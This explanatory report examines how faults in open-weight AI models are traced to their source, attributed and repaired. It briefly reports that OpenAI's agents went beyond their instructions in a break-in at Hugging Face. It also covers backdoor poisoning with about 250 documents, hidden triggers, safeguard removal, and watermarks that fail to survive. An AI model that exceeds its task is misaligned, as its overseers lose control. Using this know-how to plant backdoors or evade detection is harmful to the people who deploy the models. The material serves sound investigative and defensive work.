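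The researchers tested the method on two collections with more than 600 models in total, ranging from 30 million to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parent-child links it reported were correct, and it identified the parents of 80% to 90% of the derived models. With more prompts, it found more of the true parents but also reported more false ones, because it began to pick up weaker similarities between models that were not parent and child.

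Error rates may be higher in a real investigation. In the collection of larger models, every suspect's parent was among the candidates. An investigator may have a suspect whose parent isn't on the list, and then every positive finding is false. The share of correct findings also fell when only four controls were used, picked at random. It dropped to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other, which included many specialised models.

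An invented example shows what the statistics can establish. Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the suspect agrees with the candidate 62% of the time and with an unrelated control 48% of the time. The average of the two rates is 55%, and a simple two-proportion test gives:

*z* = (0.62 − 0.48) / √(0.55 × 0.45 × 2/1000) ≈ 0.14 / 0.0222 ≈ 6.3

If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a lead this large less than once in a billion tries. The simple test treats the two percentages as coming from separate sets of prompts. A test that accounts for the shared prompts would be more exact, but with these figures it would give a *z* of at least 4.7, however the agreements overlapped.

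The suspect really is more similar to the candidate than to the control, but shared training data may be the reason. Nikolić and colleagues found 62% agreement between two versions of Pythia-410M, a small model that the research group EleutherAI had pretrained separately on nearly the same text, compared with an average of 33% for pairs of pretrained models. In the invented example, if the investigator adds a control trained on much the same data as the candidate, and it agrees with the suspect 61% of the time, the *z* for the candidate's lead over this control is only about 0.5, which is no evidence that the candidate is the parent.

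*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a way around this problem. Models tend to retain text from late in their training better than text from early on, so the test checks whether the suspect's output correlates with the order in which the candidate's developer presented its training data. A model trained on the same text in a different random order should show no such correlation. The test requires at least part of the developer's record of that order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so nobody can run it if the developer has disappeared without publishing the record.

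Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, also complicates tracing. The new model may agree with the original unusually often even though they share no weights, and Zhu and colleagues' test counts them as independent. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI accused Moonshot of widespread distillation. Comparing weights would not reveal this, even if the accusation is true.

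CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its answers suggest that faults can pass from one model to another through training data. Comparing weights would link the smaller model to the base model it started from, but the fault may well have come from R1. An investigator therefore needs to know which models supplied the training data as well as which one supplied the weights.

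The deployer's settings can also hide a relationship, since a system prompt changes what a model writes. *Stemma* (2026) tests whether the underlying models are related even if their deployers configure them differently. It needs only ordinary text from the suspect, but it also needs the probabilities that the source model assigns to possible next tokens. Anyone can calculate these if the source model is open-weight. Like Nikolić and colleagues' test, the method assumes that nobody has altered the suspect to avoid detection.

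### Fingerprints and signed records

A developer can make tracing easier by marking a model before release. In one method that Zhu and colleagues describe, the developer fine-tunes the model on a secret random string. Anyone who knows the string can later type its beginning into a suspect model, using an ordinary chat window, and see whether the model supplies the rest. If the developer closes down without passing on the string, investigators can't use this test.

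In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review such marks and find that few are durable. Some watermarks depend on the program that selects each token, and a user can switch them off. Others are part of the weights, but quantising, fine-tuning, merging or pruning the model can make them undetectable in its text. Some marks in the weights withstand deliberate attempts to remove them but not distillation. By contrast, the similarity that Zhu and colleagues measure required no planning by the developer and was still there after 750 billion tokens of further training.

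A digital signature lets anyone check that a file is exactly the one the developer published, which helps establish which version was running during an incident. But changing a single weight makes the signature invalid, so it can't link an altered copy to the original. To make that link, everyone who modifies the model would have to sign a new record naming the version they started from, and an investigator could follow the records back to the original. A record could still be false, because a signature only proves who signed it.

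Cryptographic proofs of training are meant to close this gap. For example, they would let a developer prove that it had left certain data out of training without revealing the data it did use. Casper and colleagues think these proofs currently require far too much computation for models with billions of weights and trillions of pieces of training data. They also found no mention of any method for tracing the model after release in the technical reports of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025. Some developers may use such methods without reporting them.

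### Disputes over undisclosed lineage

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model without disclosing that the model was built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the connection after users noticed references to Kimi. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026), the connection became known after Kimi employees examined the model.

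Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest went into Cursor's own training, but that split doesn't show where any particular fault came from. Cursor later published a paper on its training method, which it also used for Composer 2.5, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists Composer 2.5's additional training data as undisclosed. So a customer who finds a fault now knows that Moonshot's training could be involved, but still can't inspect what Cursor added. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that several prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models by July, so similar cases may follow.

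A mistaken accusation in South Korea shows why a comparison needs a baseline. On 1 January 2026, the head of another company claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from the startup Upstage, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open-weight model. Upstage had built Solar for a government-funded project that required participants to train their models from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the accusation was based on a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the values inside a model.

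Such parameters usually start at 1 and stay positive, so they can look alike in unrelated models. Cosine similarity is a common measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For two unrelated lists, each with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, it would be about 1 / (1 + 0.2<sup>2</sup>), or 96%. *solar vs glm*, an analysis from the accuser's own repository, concludes that LayerNorm alone can't settle whether one model derives from another.

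Upstage had better evidence in its training logs and checkpoints. The day after the accusation, it showed them to about 70 people from industry and government and streamed the event online, Digital Today reports. *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the dispute ended within days with a public apology. A company that had discarded its checkpoints would have found it much harder to clear its name.

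An earlier accusation against Huawei was not resolved as clearly. In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI reported an "extraordinary correlation" between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Huawei denied the next day that it had built the model by further training someone else's, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder notes that the analysis, which found the similarity mainly in the models' attention parameters, was later deleted from GitHub. The Solar case gives reason to be cautious about such a correlation, but Huawei's denial alone doesn't disprove the accusation.

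### Assigning a fault to the parent or the child

Once the investigator knows the parent, they should run parent and child many times on the same input with the same settings. Only the outputs show whether the extra training introduced the fault, though comparing the models' activations can also show what that training was about. In the pharmacy case, the investigator should test both models with and without the chain's system prompt. The invented rates below show how often each combination might give the wrong dose, depending on where the fault lies.

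| Source of the fault | Original model, no prompt | Original model, chain's prompt | Fine-tuned model, no prompt | Fine-tuned model, chain's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| System prompt | 1% | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| Fine-tuning and prompt together | 1% | 1% | 1% | 20% |

In the last row, neither the small company nor the chain would have found the fault by testing its own contribution alone. Real results will be less clear, and several sources may each add a few percentage points.

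If a model has several ancestors, the investigator can test each one and look for the earliest with the fault. For a merged model, this means testing every model that went into it. If none of them has the fault, the merge probably introduced it. If a modifier trained its model on another model's answers, the investigator should also test that other model.

The parent may have contributed to a fault that only the child shows. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which harmless-looking fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards and brought out dangerous behaviour. In such cases, the original developer trained in the dangerous ability and the modifier weakened the safeguards against it, perhaps without knowing. To test for this, the investigator can fine-tune a fresh copy of the parent on unrelated harmless data. If the same fault appears, the weakness was already in the parent, and other models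 derived from it may have it too.

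## What changes when someone intended the harm?

When someone intended the harm, unlike in the case of the pharmacy's assistant, the investigator has to find that person as well as a fault. That person has good reason to hide the evidence, and with an open-weight model they may be the only one who has it.

### Misuse, altered models and planted faults

In the simplest case, a user misuses an unaltered model. A fraudster asks for an email that looks like it came from a bank, and the model writes one. The fraudster's decision is a root cause, and the model's failure to refuse may be another. But a bank employee could make the same request for honest reasons, so there may be nothing in the weights to repair. Investigators could establish the user's intention only from the user's other prompts and what the user did with the email.

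A modifier can also remove a model's safeguards or train it further for a harmful purpose. The root causes are then the modifier's training and the dangerous ability that the original developer had already given the model. Such changes are common. OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, and *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) counts hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed. Anyone can confirm the removal by giving the original and the altered copy the same dangerous requests and comparing how often each refuses. The modifier's motive is harder to establish, since some people remove safeguards because a model refuses harmless questions. The person who later does harm with the copy may not know the modifier.

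An attacker can introduce a fault into a model that other people will use in good faith, either by planting text in the developer's training data or by uploading an altered copy of the model. The deployer is then a victim too. The root cause is the planted text or the alteration, and perhaps also the developer's or deployer's failure to check what it was using.

| Case | Evidence of the cause | Who holds it |
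|---|---|---|
| Misuse of an unaltered model | Prompts, answers and what the user did with them | The service that ran the model, if there was one; otherwise the user |
| Safeguards removed or harmful training added | Differences in behaviour between the original and the copy; the added training data | Anyone with both models, for the behaviour; the modifier, for the data |
| Fault planted in training data | The planted documents and the inputs that set off the fault | The developer, unless it published the data; the deployer, for the inputs |
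| Fault planted in an uploaded copy | Differences from the original file; the uploader's account | Anyone with both files; the hosting platform, for the account |

### What a closed provider can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how much a provider can learn from its own logs. It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Anthropic confidently identifies the models involved. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no misuse of the more capable Fable and Mythos models apart from one case of illicit distillation.

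It is more careful about naming people. It says one espionage operation, aimed mainly at Ukrainian and other European targets, is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. It places a second group of attackers "likely" in the Chinese city of Changsha and says it identified two of them as university students. It describes a third group as "suspected" affiliates of ShinyHunters, which is known for stealing data and demanding payment. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the Changsha and ShinyHunters attackers and, where appropriate, shared information with the authorities.

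The account used in an attack doesn't always belong to the attacker. One French-speaking attacker spent a month targeting European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The attacker's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' rightful owners, so the account records led back to the owners, who were victims themselves. Anthropic adds that the skill behind an attack is no longer a reliable clue to who carried it out, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that used to need a team of specialists.

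A provider also sees only what happens on its own service. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to study. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of these accounts used AI to write malware. That figure may not hold for attackers in general, because those who most want to avoid being watched have a reason to choose an open-weight model, and they would be missing from the sample.

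### When the attacker runs the model

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machine doesn't need an account with its developer. No company receives the prompts or has to keep a log, and no company can suspend the attacker's access. Unless investigators find the attacker or the machine, they can only study what the attack did to the victim's systems.

Public reports on such attacks are much vaguer than Anthropic's. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that attackers were combining automated attack software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers supply unauthorised access to closed models,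 so the statement covers both open and closed models without linking any particular attack to either.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC was more specific about the attack software, naming Artex as the most prominent program and listing five others. But this doesn't identify the attacker, since the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex. Neither article quotes the NCSC as naming a model or a culprit.

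CrowdStrike gave more detail about one case, an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. Its analyst Eric Loui said the attacker chose the target and asked a model to find a way in. After 90 minutes the agent had found a weakness and exploited it. CrowdStrike therefore knew roughly what the attacker had typed, but CyberScoop doesn't report how CrowdStrike learned this, which model was involved or who the attacker was. Loui also said that attackers easily get past the safeguards of older open models such as DeepSeek's, and AISI's testers found the same.

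This difference in detail has other causes besides open weights. The NCSC was writing a short public warning and may know more than it published. Other analysts told CyberScoop that attackers increasingly build new software for each attack, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its tools.

Victims still have their own logs, which can be detailed. The NCSC considers current attack programs noisy and therefore easy to detect, although it warns that later ones may be stealthier. However, an attack log mostly records actions, which may not show what kind of model took them. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the July 2026 break-in and still guessed wrongly about the kind of model behind it.

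### What prompts and seized computers can add

Hugging Face also couldn't tell from its logs whether anyone had ordered the attack. OpenAI's agents had actually gone beyond their instructions. If investigators recover an agent's instructions, they can distinguish a person who asked for a break-in from one whose agent exceeded its task. Without the instructions, they may suspect an innocent operator, and someone who did order an attack can blame the agent.

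Attackers sometimes leave such evidence by accident. Anthropic investigated a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who had exposed a server's address and the access codes for several automated messaging accounts. Someone running an open-weight model could make the same mistakes and might also leave prompts on a victim's system.

A seized computer could supply much more, including the weights, saved prompts, settings and attack software. If the weights file is identical to a published one, the investigator knows which model it is. If someone has altered it, lineage tests may still identify the model it was derived from. The investigator can then run the model on the saved prompts and see whether it produces the commands recorded in the victim's logs.

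Police may not find all of this. The attacker may have encrypted the disk or deleted the prompts, or the software may never have saved them. If the attacker rented the hardware, the rental company may have payment details and network records but no prompts. A model found on the machine may not be the one used in the attack, so investigators have to check its files and logs against the attack's timing and commands.

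The model names in saved records can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a reseller that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to another model. An attacker who had bought that access could unknowingly give investigators the wrong name.

### How few documents a planted fault needs

A planted fault is harder to investigate because it can stay hidden until a particular word or phrase, called a trigger, appears in the input. This kind of fault is called a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much planted text it takes to create one in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research institute.

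The researchers chose a harmless fault, in which the model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents in the training data. They also varied the amount of ordinary text for the two smaller sizes and trained each version three times with different random seeds, which made 72 models.

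The fault appeared at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest model had trained on about 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of them. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. In these experiments, the effect did not weaken when a model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text.

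So few documents would be hard to find even in published data. Suppose 250 of the 3.2 billion documents behind the largest OLMo 2 model were planted and an investigator read a random million. The chance of seeing even one would be:

1 − (1 − 250 / 3,200,000,000)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 7.5%

An investigator who knew the trigger could search for its exact wording instead, but only if the developer had published the data.

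The trigger is hard to guess from the weights alone. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10<sup>15</sup> possible three-token phrases, far too many to try. Even a close guess may fail, because when Souly and colleagues planted other backdoors, the models mostly behaved normally in response to phrases similar to the trigger. The automated investigator in *AuditBench* could discover many planted behaviours by questioning a model on different subjects, but a backdoored model can answer normally until someone enters the trigger.

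The trigger is much easier to find after an incident if the deployer kept the full input, because it is probably somewhere in that input. The investigator can remove one part at a time and rerun the model until the fault disappears. This would identify the trigger but not how the model learned to respond to it. If the original published model has the same fault, the investigator needs the training data to find the planted documents. Those documents may lead to a web page without revealing who wrote it.

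A fault can have a trigger even if nobody planted it, as when formal vocabulary made Tülu 3 produce unwanted code. A trigger would be much stronger evidence of intent if it were a meaningless phrase that appeared only in a few hundred strange documents.

It is still uncertain how well these results carry over to finished assistants. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish fault survives realistic post-training, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. Further training on ordinary text gradually weakened a different fault they planted, which made a model switch from English to German.

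Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the case of an altered copy. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Again, the number of planted examples mattered most, and increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The model's scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so someone who downloads such a copy can't rely on those tests to reveal the fault.

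### What a developer can test before release

Developers can try to find out what a skilled modifier could turn an open-weight model into, even though they can't know who will misuse it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that safety tests should cover the changes a malicious party could feasibly make, since people may use a different version from the one the developer released.

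*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. Before the release, its researchers trained some versions to stop refusing dangerous requests and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They assumed a technically skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They mainly wanted to know whether any version would reach the danger level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

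OpenAI concluded that none of the altered versions reached High. Overall, they performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below High. The extra training improved many of the biology scores, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while an altered version scored above the human experts. Testing only the released model would have missed this ability. But the altered version did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

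The extra training in hacking made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. In simulated attacks on computer networks, every model tested failed every time unless it received hints.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might get more out of the model with better training data or tools. Attackers can also apply methods invented after the release. The results are even weaker evidence about newer, more capable models.

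METR reviewed the plan and early results before OpenAI ran the tests on gpt-oss. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's table lists eight. METR considers five of the urgent ones implemented and the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for the High level, only partly addressed. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance but didn't share them, so outsiders who see the model's scores can't tell what score would have stopped the release.

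The review had a narrow scope. OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change. METR also notes that OpenAI's scenario left out one route to harm. A biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for legitimate research and publish the result, and an attacker could then start from the more capable copy.

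### Is the release one of the causes?

When an attacker uses a published model, the attacker's decision is clearly a root cause. It is less clear whether the developer's decision to publish is another. Since removing a root cause would prevent a recurrence, the answer depends on what attackers would have done without the release. Researchers call the difference it makes its marginal risk:

marginal risk = P(harm with the release) − P(harm without the release)

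Both probabilities take into account everything else an attacker could use, including other open-weight models, closed models and ordinary software. Wallace and colleagues gave these alternatives more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a developer can do little after publishing the weights. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that the release might add a little to biological capabilities but that its marginal risk was small.

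Özcan and colleagues object that this approach measures risk against a baseline that keeps changing, uses a company's internal framework and lacks outside oversight. They write that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. METR's review partly addresses the objection about oversight, since outsiders examined OpenAI's method, but nobody outside the company had a say in the decision.

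The rising baseline is the more serious problem. Suppose each new model scores 3 points higher than the best one already available, on a test with a margin of error of 4 points. Every developer could truthfully report no clear increase, yet after ten releases the score would have risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

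The comparison can also excuse every developer. If two equally capable models are available, each developer can argue that the attacker would have used the other model instead. Both may be right, even though the attack would have been impossible if neither had released a model. The definition of a root cause works poorly here, because removing either release alone would not have prevented the attack.

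Measuring marginal risk is difficult even for a single release. OpenAI trained gpt-oss for malicious use but didn't do the same with the rival models, so the rivals looked weaker than they would be in an attacker's hands. This exaggerates the risk gpt-oss adds, so it doesn't undermine OpenAI's conclusion. Other problems could exaggerate or understate that risk. Some results had margins of error of several points, most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the real tasks, and an attacker may prefer a model that is easier to run or retrain over one with a slightly better score. The comparison with o3 has a further weakness. A closed model's provider can detect misuse and ban the user, so an open model with the same score may not carry the same risk.

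The NCSC's findings support both sides. According to Martin, the agency said that none of the weaknesses in the recent attacks were new and that the automated tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. On this evidence, attackers could have carried out many of the same attacks without AI. But the agency also found that attackers now work faster, more persistently and more cheaply, which could mean more attacks overall. Withholding open-weight models might have prevented some of the extra attacks, but it might also have sent more attackers to the illegal resellers. The NCSC's published comments don't show how many attackers already use those resellers.

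The evidence may be clearer in a single case. If police found several equally capable models on the attacker's computer, withholding any one of them would probably have made little difference. If a closed provider had banned the attacker, who then succeeded only after downloading an open-weight model with no close rival, there would be a strong case that the release was one of the causes. Whether the developer would also be liable for misuse it could foresee is a separate legal question.

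## What can be repaired after release, and who repairs it?

Suppose the pharmacy chain has traced the wrong dose to the original developer's weights. Within the hour, it can stop its own assistant from answering questions about doses, but the fault remains in every other business's copy of the model. To protect those businesses, someone has to report the fault, someone has to confirm it, and someone has to publish a corrected version. Then each deployer has to hear about the new version and switch to it.

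### From a report to a repair

Open-source software has an established routine for repairs after release. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert, who founded the web publishing system Drupal, describes how its security team works. When someone privately reports a weakness, the team keeps it secret until a fix is ready, then publishes the fix with an advisory telling site owners to upgrade. The team can't make them upgrade, because anyone may copy and change Drupal, but this timing gives them a fair chance to protect themselves.

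The developer of a closed model can switch its customers back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not recall.

| Step | Closed model | Open-weight model, developer active | Open-weight model, developer gone |
|---|---|---|---|
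| Report the fault | To the developer | To the developer | Perhaps on the model's page, where nobody may answer |
| Confirm it | The developer | Anyone with the weights and the original input | Anyone with the weights and the original input |
| Correct it | The developer changes its service | The developer publishes new weights | A third party may try |
| Tell deployers | The developer contacts its customers | The developer makes a public announcement | Whoever notices may spread the word |
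| Switch | The developer can switch everyone | Each deployer decides | Each deployer decides, if a corrected version exists |

The second step is little harder without the developer, because an outsider can rerun the model and show that the fault is real. Correcting the fault is harder, since the training records may have disappeared with the developer. The announcement is also harder, because deployers looking for news will probably check the model's official page, and the people who could edit it may have moved on unless a law or contract obliges them to stay involved.

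### Why weights are harder to patch than code

A programmer can usually fix a bug by changing only the lines that cause it, even if the person who wrote them has disappeared. A model has no such lines, because training spreads what it learns over billions of weights, and the same weights contribute to many behaviours.

How hard a fault is to repair depends on where it came from. The pharmacy chain can correct a bad system prompt in minutes. If the wrong dose came from the small company's conversations, the company can correct them and repeat its fine-tuning from the same base model. Properly repairing a fault from reinforcement learning requires the grader and a checkpoint from before that stage. Repairing a fault from pretraining may mean starting almost from the beginning, which only someone with the data and a great deal of hardware can do.

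Adjusting the finished model is cheaper, but Casper and colleagues report that current methods are fragile. One method is unlearning, further training meant to remove particular knowledge. Researchers who propose unlearning methods often report that the removal survives hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. When other researchers test these methods, even the best fail after several hundred training steps. Methods that resist longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

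A pharmacy has no reason to undo a repair on purpose, so this weakness matters more for dangerous knowledge than for a wrong dose. But the pharmacy could still undo a repair by accident if it fine-tunes the model again.

Another method changes a specific belief by editing selected weights or by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that such a change may not generalise and may also alter other beliefs. An edit that corrects the dose might fail when a customer words the question differently, or it might change the answer about a related medicine. Deployers therefore need to test a corrected model before they install it.

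A correction also does not spread to derivative models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 known descendants. If IBM corrected the original, the people who made those models would have to repeat their fine-tuning, merging or compression on the new version.

### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion 1.5

One well-documented failure to withdraw a model involves Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from written descriptions. The company Runway released it in October 2022. According to Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), Runway developed the model with a research group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, and Stability AI supplied the computing. The training images came from LAION-5B, the nonprofit LAION's public list of more than five billion links to captioned web images.

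In June 2023, Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, and the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that offenders were using the model to make sexual images of children. That December, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) showed that the dataset itself included child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers compared digital fingerprints of the dataset's images with databases of known abuse images, so they did not have to view the images themselves. 404 Media reported that they found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts validated 1,008.

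This was possible because LAION had published its list. With only the weights, the researchers could have shown that the model could produce such images, but they would have found it much harder to show that Runway had trained it on any.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from the press a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. Drupal's security team would have told the maintainer first. An earlier warning would have let LAION withdraw the dataset sooner, but that would not have removed the copies others had already downloaded.

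Cleaning the dataset took eight months. Child-protection organisations gave LAION about 16 million fingerprints of known or suspected abuse images. In early 2023, LAION had computed fingerprints of the images its dataset linked to, to guard against tampering, so it could compare the two sets without opening any links. It removed 2,236 matching links, more than half of them probably dead, and released the cleaned dataset on 30 August 2024.

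People with an old copy of the dataset could compare their list with the new one and delete any entries the new one lacked, instead of downloading everything again. LAION had also removed tens of millions of other entries, so nobody can tell from the comparison which links led to abuse images. This works much like a software patch because each entry in a dataset can be deleted without affecting the rest, whereas a picture can't be deleted from a model's weights in the same way.

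The Stanford report recommended that models trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Stable Diffusion 1.5 nevertheless stayed on its main Hugging Face page until 29 August 2024. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that the model was downloaded there more than six million times in the month before its removal. The article's writers had been asking the companies why it was still available. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called the removal a planned retirement of models and code "that have not been actively maintained".

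The other companies involved described their roles narrowly. Stability AI stressed that it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down. Civitai, another hosting platform, kept the model and hundreds of derivatives online, saying that it didn't know what data the model had been trained on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. These statements may all be true, but nobody was in charge of the remaining copies.

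Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archive on Hugging Face, includes a file identical to Runway's original. Comfy-Org keeps it for purposes such as testing old models, and an investigator could use it too. Some people learned from other users that Runway's original had been taken down. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai told readers to use something else but didn't give a reason or name a replacement.

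Stability AI says it filtered the training data for later versions of Stable Diffusion. But Thorn reported in 2024 that derivatives of version 1.5, further trained on adult sexual images, were still the most popular tools among offenders making child sexual abuse material. A safer successor helps people who want the fault repaired, but these offenders didn't want it repaired.

It is also uncertain how far cleaner data would have repaired the model. According to Thorn, a model can become able to produce abuse images either by learning from such images directly or by combining what it learned from adult sexual images with what it learned from ordinary pictures of children. Finding abuse images in the dataset doesn't show which mattered more. Someone would have to retrain the model without those images to find out. Thorn thinks that better original training data would have had limited effect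 unless the hobbyists who later fine-tuned the model had taken the same care.

Outsiders could discover the fault because LAION had published the dataset, but nobody could withdraw the model completely because Runway had published the weights. With most open-weight models today, outsiders can neither inspect the training data for such faults nor recall the model if one is found.

### How often people update models

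Studies of Hugging Face suggest that many models change little after their owners upload them. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) examined about 380,000 models and 2.5 million commits (recorded sets of changes), an average of six or seven per model, including those that set up the page. It counted 224,789 edits to the description file and 137,669 to the most commonly edited weights file. These counts seem to include each file's first upload, so corrections to existing weights must be rarer still. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites research in which changes to weights became less common relative to changes in documentation and settings as models got older.

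These figures don't show how many known faults went unrepaired. Some of the models may have been experiments that nobody used, and others may have worked well enough to need no changes.

*On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that fixes get lost on the way. Many developers keep their training code on GitHub and distribute the weights through Hugging Face. The study followed 325 model families across both sites. Changes on GitHub took an average of almost 16 days to appear on Hugging Face, and some fixes on one site never reached the other. In 39% of the families, activity on the two sites barely overlapped, and often updates stopped on one site while work continued on the other. The researchers think the true gap is probably larger, because they compared the timing of changes without tracing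 each one.

Deployers are also slow to switch models. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) studied 323 software projects that use open models. The projects changed their models in only 14% of updates, about a third as often as they changed their software libraries. Even library updates can be slow, since the paper cites earlier work in which many projects put them off for fear of breaking something. The projects also tended to add new models while keeping the old ones. Some were unsure how an existing model behaved and added another to test it. A project that adds a corrected model but keeps the faulty one running for another task still has the fault.

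Providers of closed models can make deployers stop using an old model by shutting it down. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. A shutdown takes the model's faults out of use, but it also prevents outsiders from studying them. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found 1,348 papers for which the major providers had shut down every closed model used, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, which would at least let the company investigate an old fault.

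### What platforms, deployers and third parties can do

When the developer is gone, a hosting platform may be the only organisation that can still change the model's official page. Buytaert points out that a platform controls what it displays about a model's origin, which checks it runs on files and who may download them. It can remove a faulty model, restrict access to it or attach a warning.

Hugging Face used this power after Thorn alerted it to a leftover copy of the original LAION-5B. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public notice that appears to concern this copy, Hugging Face staff member yjernite recommended that the uploader update the dataset or remove it. Hugging Face later disabled access. The process worked, but only after an outsider had found the copy. Casper and colleagues write that large platforms can struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules.

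Removing a model from a major platform makes it much harder to get. But a warning may be more useful to honest deployers, because it can describe the fault and link to a better version, whereas from a missing file they learn only that their software no longer works. The platform could also show the warning on the page of any derivative whose listed parent is the faulty model.

Deployers can act fastest. Without the developer's help, the pharmacy chain could rewrite its prompt, add a filter that blocks answers about doses, require a pharmacist's approval or go back to an older model. But these measures protect only the chain's own customers, and the fault may return if someone changes the prompt or removes the filter.

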